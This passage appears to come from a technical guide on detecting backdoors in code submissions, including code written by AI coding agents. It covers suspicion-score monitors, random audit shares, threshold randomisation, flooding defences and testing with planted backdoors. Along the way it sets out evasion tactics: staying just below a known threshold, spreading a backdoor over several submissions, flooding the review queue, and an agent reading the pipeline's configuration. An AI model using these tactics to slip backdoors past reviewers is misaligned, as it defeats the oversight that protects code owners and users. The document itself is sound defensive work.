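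Based on the published figures, the priorities probably failed because the budget never reached lower-priority alerts. One top-priority alert type produced 44,100 false alarms per period, far more than a budget of 1,000 could cover. Four of the seven simulated attacks raised no top-priority alerts, so an attacker could use any of them without risk. A pipeline that only ever searches its highest-scoring submissions has the same weakness.

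The learned policy lost only about 5% when the defender misjudged the attacker's resources. It also beat the alternatives against less careful attackers. Learning such a policy for code would require realistic simulated backdoors and attackers, so most teams should start with a reserved share, which needs neither.

### Submissions just below the threshold

A sharp, known threshold gives people a reason to stay just under it, and this can show in the team's records. If the threshold is 2%, the number of submissions should change smoothly around that score, so a pile-up at 1.9% with a gap at 2.1% needs an explanation. The explanation may be harmless, because honest developers also learn what gets their work delayed.

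The team can draw a new threshold for each submission, for example uniformly at random between 1% and 3%. A submission at 1.9% then has a 45% chance of escalation. The drawback is that the pipeline will sometimes skip a submission at 2.5% and search one at 1.5%. Submissions below 1% still never reach the threshold, so randomizing it can't replace the reserved share.

Repeated feedback helps an attacker more than knowing the threshold does. The pipeline should therefore give submitters the reason for a hold but not the score. It should keep a submission's highest score across all revisions until a reviewer clears the submission. A check should also finish even if the author withdraws the change, since otherwise an attacker who notices the check can back out without consequence.

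### Changes spread over several submissions

A monitor that scores each submission separately can miss a backdoor whose parts arrive weeks apart. One answer is to add up suspicion by author and by region of code, such as the login module. If a region has received submissions with scores $p_1, \dots, p_n$, and the scores are independent, the chance that at least one is harmful is

$$1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n).$$

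Five submissions at 1% give 4.9%, which would deserve a long search even though each submission alone might not.

This method causes false alarms in busy regions. Two hundred ordinary submissions scored at 0.1% each combine to 18%, so the team should compare each region's combined score with its usual level. For agent-written code, the team should combine scores by the person who assigned the task, not by the bot account.

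The formula also can't detect pieces that look harmless on their own and do harm only when combined, so the team has to check the merged code. Once a week, the monitor can review all of a region's changes as a single diff against the last version that passed a thorough check. The fuzzer should compare against that same version. If it compares each commit only with the previous one, behaviour added in small steps can become part of the trusted baseline.

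Checking merged code can also be efficient. Suppose the 890 low-scoring submissions fall into 40 regions, and the team splits its 100 reserved hours equally among them. Each region gets 2.5 hours, or about 2.2 after set-up. Searching a whole region is slower than searching one change. Assuming this cuts the detection rate per hour to a tenth, the team would still catch a given backdoor about 10% of the time, compared with 3.3% for one-hour checks on random submissions. The advantage disappears if the rate falls by more than a factor of about 30. These checks come after the merge, so an attacker may already have used the backdoor.

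### A flooded queue

An attacker can also try to use up the team's hours. If 100 extra submissions with a score of 10% arrive in the example week, the formula assigns all 500 hours to the top class and none to the submissions at 1%. A faulty agent that opens too many pull requests could have the same effect.

Das and colleagues show that a rule reacting to the current mix of claims does no better than a fixed one. Their model assumes that no single person can change the mix, but an attacker can do so by flooding.

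The team can limit the damage by capping the share of hours of intensive analysis that one submitter may use in a week, say at 5%, and by setting a joint cap for all new accounts so that opening more accounts doesn't help. Submissions over the cap have to stay on hold, because if the pipeline merges them unchecked when the queue is full, an attacker can skip the check by filling the queue. The quota will delay some honest people with a lot of urgent work, so a reviewer must be able to raise it.

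The reserved share needs similar protection. If one account adds 1,000 low-scoring submissions, 25 random checks are spread over 1,890 submissions instead of 890, and the chance of catching a given backdoor falls from 2.4% to 1.1%. The team can prevent this by first picking a submitter at random and then picking one of that submitter's changes. Extra submissions from one account then lower the chance of a check only for that account's changes.

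### Repeated attempts

A 2.4% risk adds up if the attacker keeps trying. With a chance $c$ of catching each attempt, the chance of catching at least one of $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-c)^n.$$

At 2.4%, reaching an even chance takes 29 attempts. At 5.5% it takes 13, and at the equal split's 22% it takes three. These figures assume the attempts are independent and the fuzzer can reach the trigger.

How reassuring this is depends on how much an attacker gains from one success. With a 2.4% chance of detection per backdoor, an attacker merges about 40 on average before the team catches one. If a single backdoor is enough to steal the signing keys or the customer database, the attacker needs only one success, and the first attempt has a 97.6% chance of achieving it. The accumulated risk of being caught matters more when each success brings a small gain, as with an employee who looks up one patient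 record at a time, or when the attack needs many separate merges.

Catching one backdoor is much more useful if it helps the team find others that the attacker got through earlier. The team should therefore keep enough records to search everything else from the same account, task or agent session, along with any code that resembles the backdoor. This is harder if the attacker uses a new account each time, but similarities in the code may remain.

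Repeated attempts also affect how often to check each submitter. Suppose one persistent attacker is hiding among $N$ accounts. The team checks one randomly drawn account at a time, keeps no record of whom it has cleared, and always recognises the attacker when it draws the right account. If $p_i$ is the probability that account $i$ is the attacker's and $q_i$ is the chance of drawing it, the average number of checks needed is

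$$\sum_i \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

Drawing every account equally often gives $N$, and so does drawing accounts in proportion to suspicion, because every term then equals 1. The best rule draws them in proportion to the square root of suspicion. Press (2009) reached this result for security screening of travellers and stated it in the abstract of *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*. Schneier (2010) quoted that abstract in *More Research on the Effectiveness of Terrorist Profiling*.

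With 1,000 accounts whose suspicion is distributed like the scores in the example, the square-root rule needs about 590 checks instead of 1,000. It draws an account with a hundred times the suspicion of another only ten times as often, and it never excludes an account. But Press's calculation assumes that the probabilities are correct, so it guarantees nothing against an attacker who can change them.

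### How much to keep secret

Secrecy can help the defender and has few drawbacks. In the game by Tong and colleagues, the defender can only do better when the attacker knows less. A monitor's exact instructions, its scores and the random draws are all useful to an attacker, and few honest developers need them.

A team shouldn't rely on secrecy for protection, however. Blocki and colleagues argue that an audit rule, like a cipher, should remain secure when everyone knows it. Attackers can learn a rule by watching which submissions are delayed, and a coding agent with access to the repository may be able to read the pipeline's configuration. Employees know the rule too, and it has to work against them as well. Developers also have a harder time challenging a hidden rule when it delays good work.

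Publishing the rule can deter attacks. In von Stengel's game, an inspector who announces the inspection probabilities and verifiably sticks to them does better than one who can't commit to them. The violator complies until the inspections run out, then violates at every opportunity. The result assumes that getting caught ends the game for the violator, which is realistic for an employee but not for someone who can return under another name.

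The violator in that game can also count the inspections. If a team uses up its 25 random checks for the week by Wednesday, and submitters can see them, they will know that no random checks are left for Thursday. The team can avoid this by deciding at random, independently for each submission, whether to check it, but the number of checks will then vary from week to week.

A reasonable compromise is to publish the allocation rule but keep the random draws secret. The team can announce that every submission, whatever its score, has at least a 3% chance of a long check. It should make each draw only after the author can no longer change the submission, and on a machine that neither the author nor the agent can read. When the team estimates its chance of catching a deliberate attacker, it should assume the attacker knows the rule.

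## Testing whether the pipeline works

To measure how many backdoors get past the monitor and the fuzzer together, a team has to send known backdoors through the whole pipeline. Knowing how often each one detects backdoors separately may not be enough. The ROSA and Lily experiments used known backdoors to test the fuzzing stage. Most other research on planting test cases concerns ordinary vulnerabilities.

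### Three steps in a row

The pipeline catches a backdoor only if the monitor escalates the submission, the check reaches the harmful code, and the search then triggers the backdoor and recognises it. If 66% of backdoors pass the first step, 70% of those pass the second and 80% of those pass the third, the share caught is

$$0.66 \times 0.70 \times 0.80 \approx 0.37.$$

Halving the misses at the escalation step would raise this to 46%, compared with 45% for the second step and 42% for the third.

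Multiplying the percentages is exact only if each one is measured among the backdoors that passed the previous step. Teams often measure each step separately on all test cases, and the product can then be too high or too low. The pipeline catches only 16% of backdoors if none fails more than one step, and 66% if every backdoor that fails a later step also fails the first.

In practice, some backdoors are probably easy at every step and others are hard at every step. Suppose half are crude and half are careful, with these invented rates:

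| Backdoors | Escalated | Reached | Found and recognised | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude half | 92% | 90% | 95% | 79% |
| Careful half | 40% | 50% | 65% | 13% |
| Average | 66% | 70% | 80% | 46% |

The pipeline does better than 37% overall, but it misses seven in eight of the careful backdoors. Correlation can also lower the total. If the monitor mostly flags login code and the harnesses mostly cover other code, the escalation rate could be 92% for backdoors in login code and 40% for the rest, while the harnesses reach 50% and 90%. If each group contains half of the backdoors and the search finds 80% of those that are escalated and reached, the pipeline catches 33%.

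A test should therefore follow each backdoor through the whole chain and record the stage at which it was missed. For ROSARUM, Kokkonis and colleagues prepared a second copy of each program, in which a marker replaces the backdoor and prints a fixed string when an input would have triggered it. These markers allowed them to determine that the fuzzer, not the oracle, caused all of ROSA's failures. The marker belongs in a separate copy because its extra code may steer a coverage-guided fuzzer towards the trigger. *FirmReBugger* (2026), a benchmark for fuzzers that test device software, avoids this problem by leaving the programs under test unmodified and replaying the fuzzer's inputs afterwards.

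### Planting backdoors safely

People outside the team should write the backdoors, as an outside researcher did for most of ROSARUM's synthetic cases, because developers tend to plant backdoors they already know how to find. A coordinator who doesn't review code keeps the list of planted changes. Each change enters the ordinary queue, but if the pipeline clears it, the coordinator's system merges it into an isolated copy of the repository that can't publish or deploy anything. The backdoor's effect should be harmless, such as reading a dummy file. As a second safeguard, the release script stops the build if the code contains any change on the list.

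Planting five changes a week among 10,000 submissions barely affects the load and gives 60 in twelve weeks. The planted changes should go through the normal queue with the normal time limits, because parts that work in isolation can fail together. Zhang and colleagues studied DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge and found that plain fuzzing in the laboratory triggered some flaws that the competing systems had missed, though it ran only on the harnesses that led to a flaw. In the final, the network analyser Wireshark had 47 harnesses of 455 megabytes each, and the total of about 21 gigabytes could fill a machine's disk. One of Team Atlanta's agents could repair a Wireshark flaw in the laboratory, but building the program used up most of the 30 minutes that the full system allowed. Before the final, the organisers held three unscored rounds, each with more challenges and larger budgets than the last,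 which exposed problems that they and the teams could then fix.

The planted changes should cover every score band and file type, including build scripts and tests. To fill the bands, the team can have more backdoors written than it needs, score them all and pick some from each band. The results then need weighting. Take the monitor from the section on scoring, which put 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of test backdoors in its four bands, and suppose the team plants 15 in each. If the pipeline catches 12, 9, 3 and 0 of them, the raw result is 24 of 60, or 40%. Weighting each band by its share of all backdoors gives

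$$0.4 \times \tfrac{12}{15} + 0.3 \times \tfrac{9}{15} + 0.2 \times \tfrac{3}{15} + 0.1 \times \tfrac{0}{15} = 54\%.$$

The same outside authors should also submit harmless changes of similar length and style, so that only the backdoor distinguishes the planted cases. In the AI Cyber Challenge, merged changes with a planted flaw had at most 1,407 changed lines, while those without one had at least 3,200, so a system could have separated them by length alone.

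### Why planted cases are often too easy

*RTLReviewBench* (2026) measured how much artificial cases can make a reviewer look better than it is. It gave twelve language models hardware designs to review, some with a bug that a model had made while writing the code and some with a bug that the researchers had inserted by changing one operator. On the same designs, the reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs but 9 of 504 inserted ones. One plausible explanation is that an inserted bug changes a single visible symbol, whereas the code around a model's own mistake was written to look right. The reviewers rejected correct designs about equally often in both conditions (22% and 21%), so the artificial cases lowered the miss rate but barely changed the false-alarm rate. The real bugs were accidental and in hardware code, but a careful backdoor is also surrounded by code that looks right.

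One way to make more realistic cases is to start from a flaw that developers have already fixed and cancel the fix with a different edit, as *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) does. In one case, the edit brings back the old vulnerability by passing the wrong variable to a function that validates file paths. The resulting flaw has a realistic location and a known effect, although the original flaw was accidental.

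AI agents can also insert flaws in bulk, but many attempts fail. *CyberForge* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) made 16,172 attempts in C and C++ projects and produced 1,034 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about one for every 16 attempts. A vulnerability was confirmed only if the altered program passed its ordinary tests and a specific input triggered the flaw there but not in the original program. When an agent had only a single pass, 68% of its attempts compiled and passed the tests, but none could be confirmed. *AVIATOR* (2025), an earlier system by several of the same researchers, reported a success rate of 91% to 95% for single functions, without running the altered code. A team should apply the stricter test to its own planted backdoors, or it will count some that don't work as ones the pipeline missed.

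Confirmation introduces its own bias, because only cases that somebody could trigger pass. For 643 of the CyberForge vulnerabilities, the system also picked locations that an existing harness could reach, so those vulnerabilities can't be used to measure how often harnesses fail to reach the code. *In the Magma chamber* (2025) describes a similar filter in FixReverter, a tool that automatically undoes bug fixes. FixReverter discarded 71% of possible locations as unreachable, and fuzzing still reached only 24% of the bugs it inserted.

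Lbath and colleagues argue that their edits are realistic by comparing the functions they touch with those in real security patches. The difference was slightly smaller than that between two collections of real patches. This suggests that the edits are in realistic places, but it doesn't test whether a reviewer would find them equally suspicious. Also, 944 of the 1,034 edits were a single block of changed lines, whereas the xz attacker spread the backdoor over test files and a build script. Kokkonis and colleagues knew of no tool in 2025 that could automatically plant a non-trivial backdoor in arbitrary code, so people still have to write the backdoors for a good test set.

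### What a perfect score proves

The $3/n$ limit from the section on scoring applies to misses as well as false alarms. If the pipeline's true miss rate were $m$, the chance of catching all of $n$ independent planted backdoors would be $(1-m)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence:

$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

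| Backdoors, all caught | True miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 17 | 16% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

ROSA's detection of all 17 backdoors in ROSARUM is therefore consistent with a miss rate of about 16%. That figure assumes the 17 are a fair sample of real backdoors, which they aren't, because the benchmark leaves out xz. With three misses in 60 cases, the true miss rate could be about 12%.

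Most pipelines will miss far more than this. If one catches 22 of 60 backdoors, or 37%, its true catch rate is probably between 25% and 49%. That range is narrow enough to show that the pipeline lets many backdoors through, but too wide to detect a modest improvement. Reliably telling a 37% catch rate from a 47% one would take nearly 400 backdoors for each version of the pipeline. The team needs fewer if it sends the same backdoors through both versions, because it can then look directly at the cases where the outcome changed.

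Repeated runs on the same backdoor don't count as new cases. Lily's 90% detection rate on commits comes from 20 runs on each of 13 backdoors, and the rate ranged from 65% to 100% between backdoors. The margin of error is about 4 percentage points if the runs are treated as independent, but roughly twice that if the 13 backdoors are treated as the sample. Similarly, five variants of one idea by one author are closer to one case than to five.

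### Estimating what the score misses

Planted cases show how the pipeline handles backdoors that somebody thought of. The team can learn about flaws that nobody planted from the reserved share, whose submissions are chosen at random. Each flaw found there also represents flaws in submissions that the team didn't check, so a flaw in a submission that had a 1% chance of being checked counts as 100.

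In general, if $\pi_i$ is the chance that submission $i$ had of being checked, the estimated number of flaws is

$$\sum_{\text{finds}} \frac{1}{\pi_i}.$$

A flaw with a 1% chance of a check enters the sum one time in a hundred and then counts as 100, so on average it counts once. The estimate is therefore unbiased. Here is an invented month in which the team checks every escalated submission and a few of the others:

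| Group | Submissions | Chance of a check | Flaws found | Estimated flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 2,000 | 100% | 60 | 60 |
| Middle scores | 8,000 | 5% | 2 | 40 |
| Low scores | 30,000 | 1% | 1 | 100 |

Based on the raw counts, the team appears to have found 60 of 63 flaws (95%) by using the score, but the weighted estimate is 60 of 200 (30%).

One find contributes half of that total, so the estimate is very uncertain, with a standard error of about 100 flaws. The team should pool a year of results before relying on it. The method also requires that every submission had some chance of being checked and that the pipeline recorded that chance at the time. If the pipeline first draws a submitter and then one of that submitter's changes, the recorded chance has to account for both draws. Checks should run for the same length of time in every group, and even then the estimate covers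 only flaws that the checks can find.

The reserved share will usually find no backdoors, which is only weak evidence that there are none. In this example, the team checks about 300 low-scoring submissions. Even if all of them are clean, up to 1% of all low-scoring submissions, or 300, could still contain a backdoor. The reserved checks therefore mainly measure how well the score ranks accidental flaws, and the team needs planted backdoors to measure how well it ranks those.

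### Monthly readings

Zhang and colleagues usually couldn't tell why a system had missed a particular flaw in DARPA's final, because the teams had uploaded only some of their logs. For every submission, a pipeline should record the score, the versions of the monitor and the coding agent, the probability of being checked, the hours spent on it, the changed lines that never ran, and the result. Someone should review six metrics each month.

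| Reading | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation rate | Jumps while the threshold stays the same | Find out whether the agents or the monitor changed, then recalibrate |
| Waiting time | Keeps growing | Add machines or raise the threshold |
| Patch coverage | Falls | Repair the harnesses and keep the threshold |
| Unexamined share of changed lines | Rises | Add harnesses or reviewers and keep the threshold |
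| Finds per hour, by score band | A higher band yields less than a lower one | Recalibrate the score |
| Finds per hour in reserved checks | Scores just below the threshold yield as much as those just above | Lower the threshold if machines are free, or take hours from the top bands |

One month's finds are a poor reason to move the threshold, because a band that averages three finds a month can have anywhere from zero to seven by chance.

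### When the author model changes

The score bands need rechecking after every update to a major coding agent, partly because a signal can lose its meaning when the code's author changes. For example, Rabbi and Turzo found that commit message quality had little effect on whether projects accepted agents' security-related pull requests or how long they took, whereas earlier studies had found an effect for human authors. This is only indirect evidence about suspicion scores, because an accepted pull request isn't necessarily safe.

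A new model's first few hundred submissions can show whether the scores have shifted. If 5% of the old model's submissions exceeded the threshold, about 20 of the new model's first 400 should too, and the count would usually fall between 12 and 28 by chance. A count of 40 would mean that the scores have shifted. A count in the normal range doesn't prove that the monitor still works, because the new model could hide a backdoor better while its ordinary code scores the same as before.

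The team should therefore also have the new model write ordinary changes, ask the outside authors to add backdoors to them, and run the modified changes through the pipeline. Some of the backdoors should be new, since a model may have seen published test cases in training. The AI Cyber Challenge's organisers wrote most of their flaws by hand for this reason. Until the team has the results, it can give the new model's low-scoring submissions more of the reserved share.
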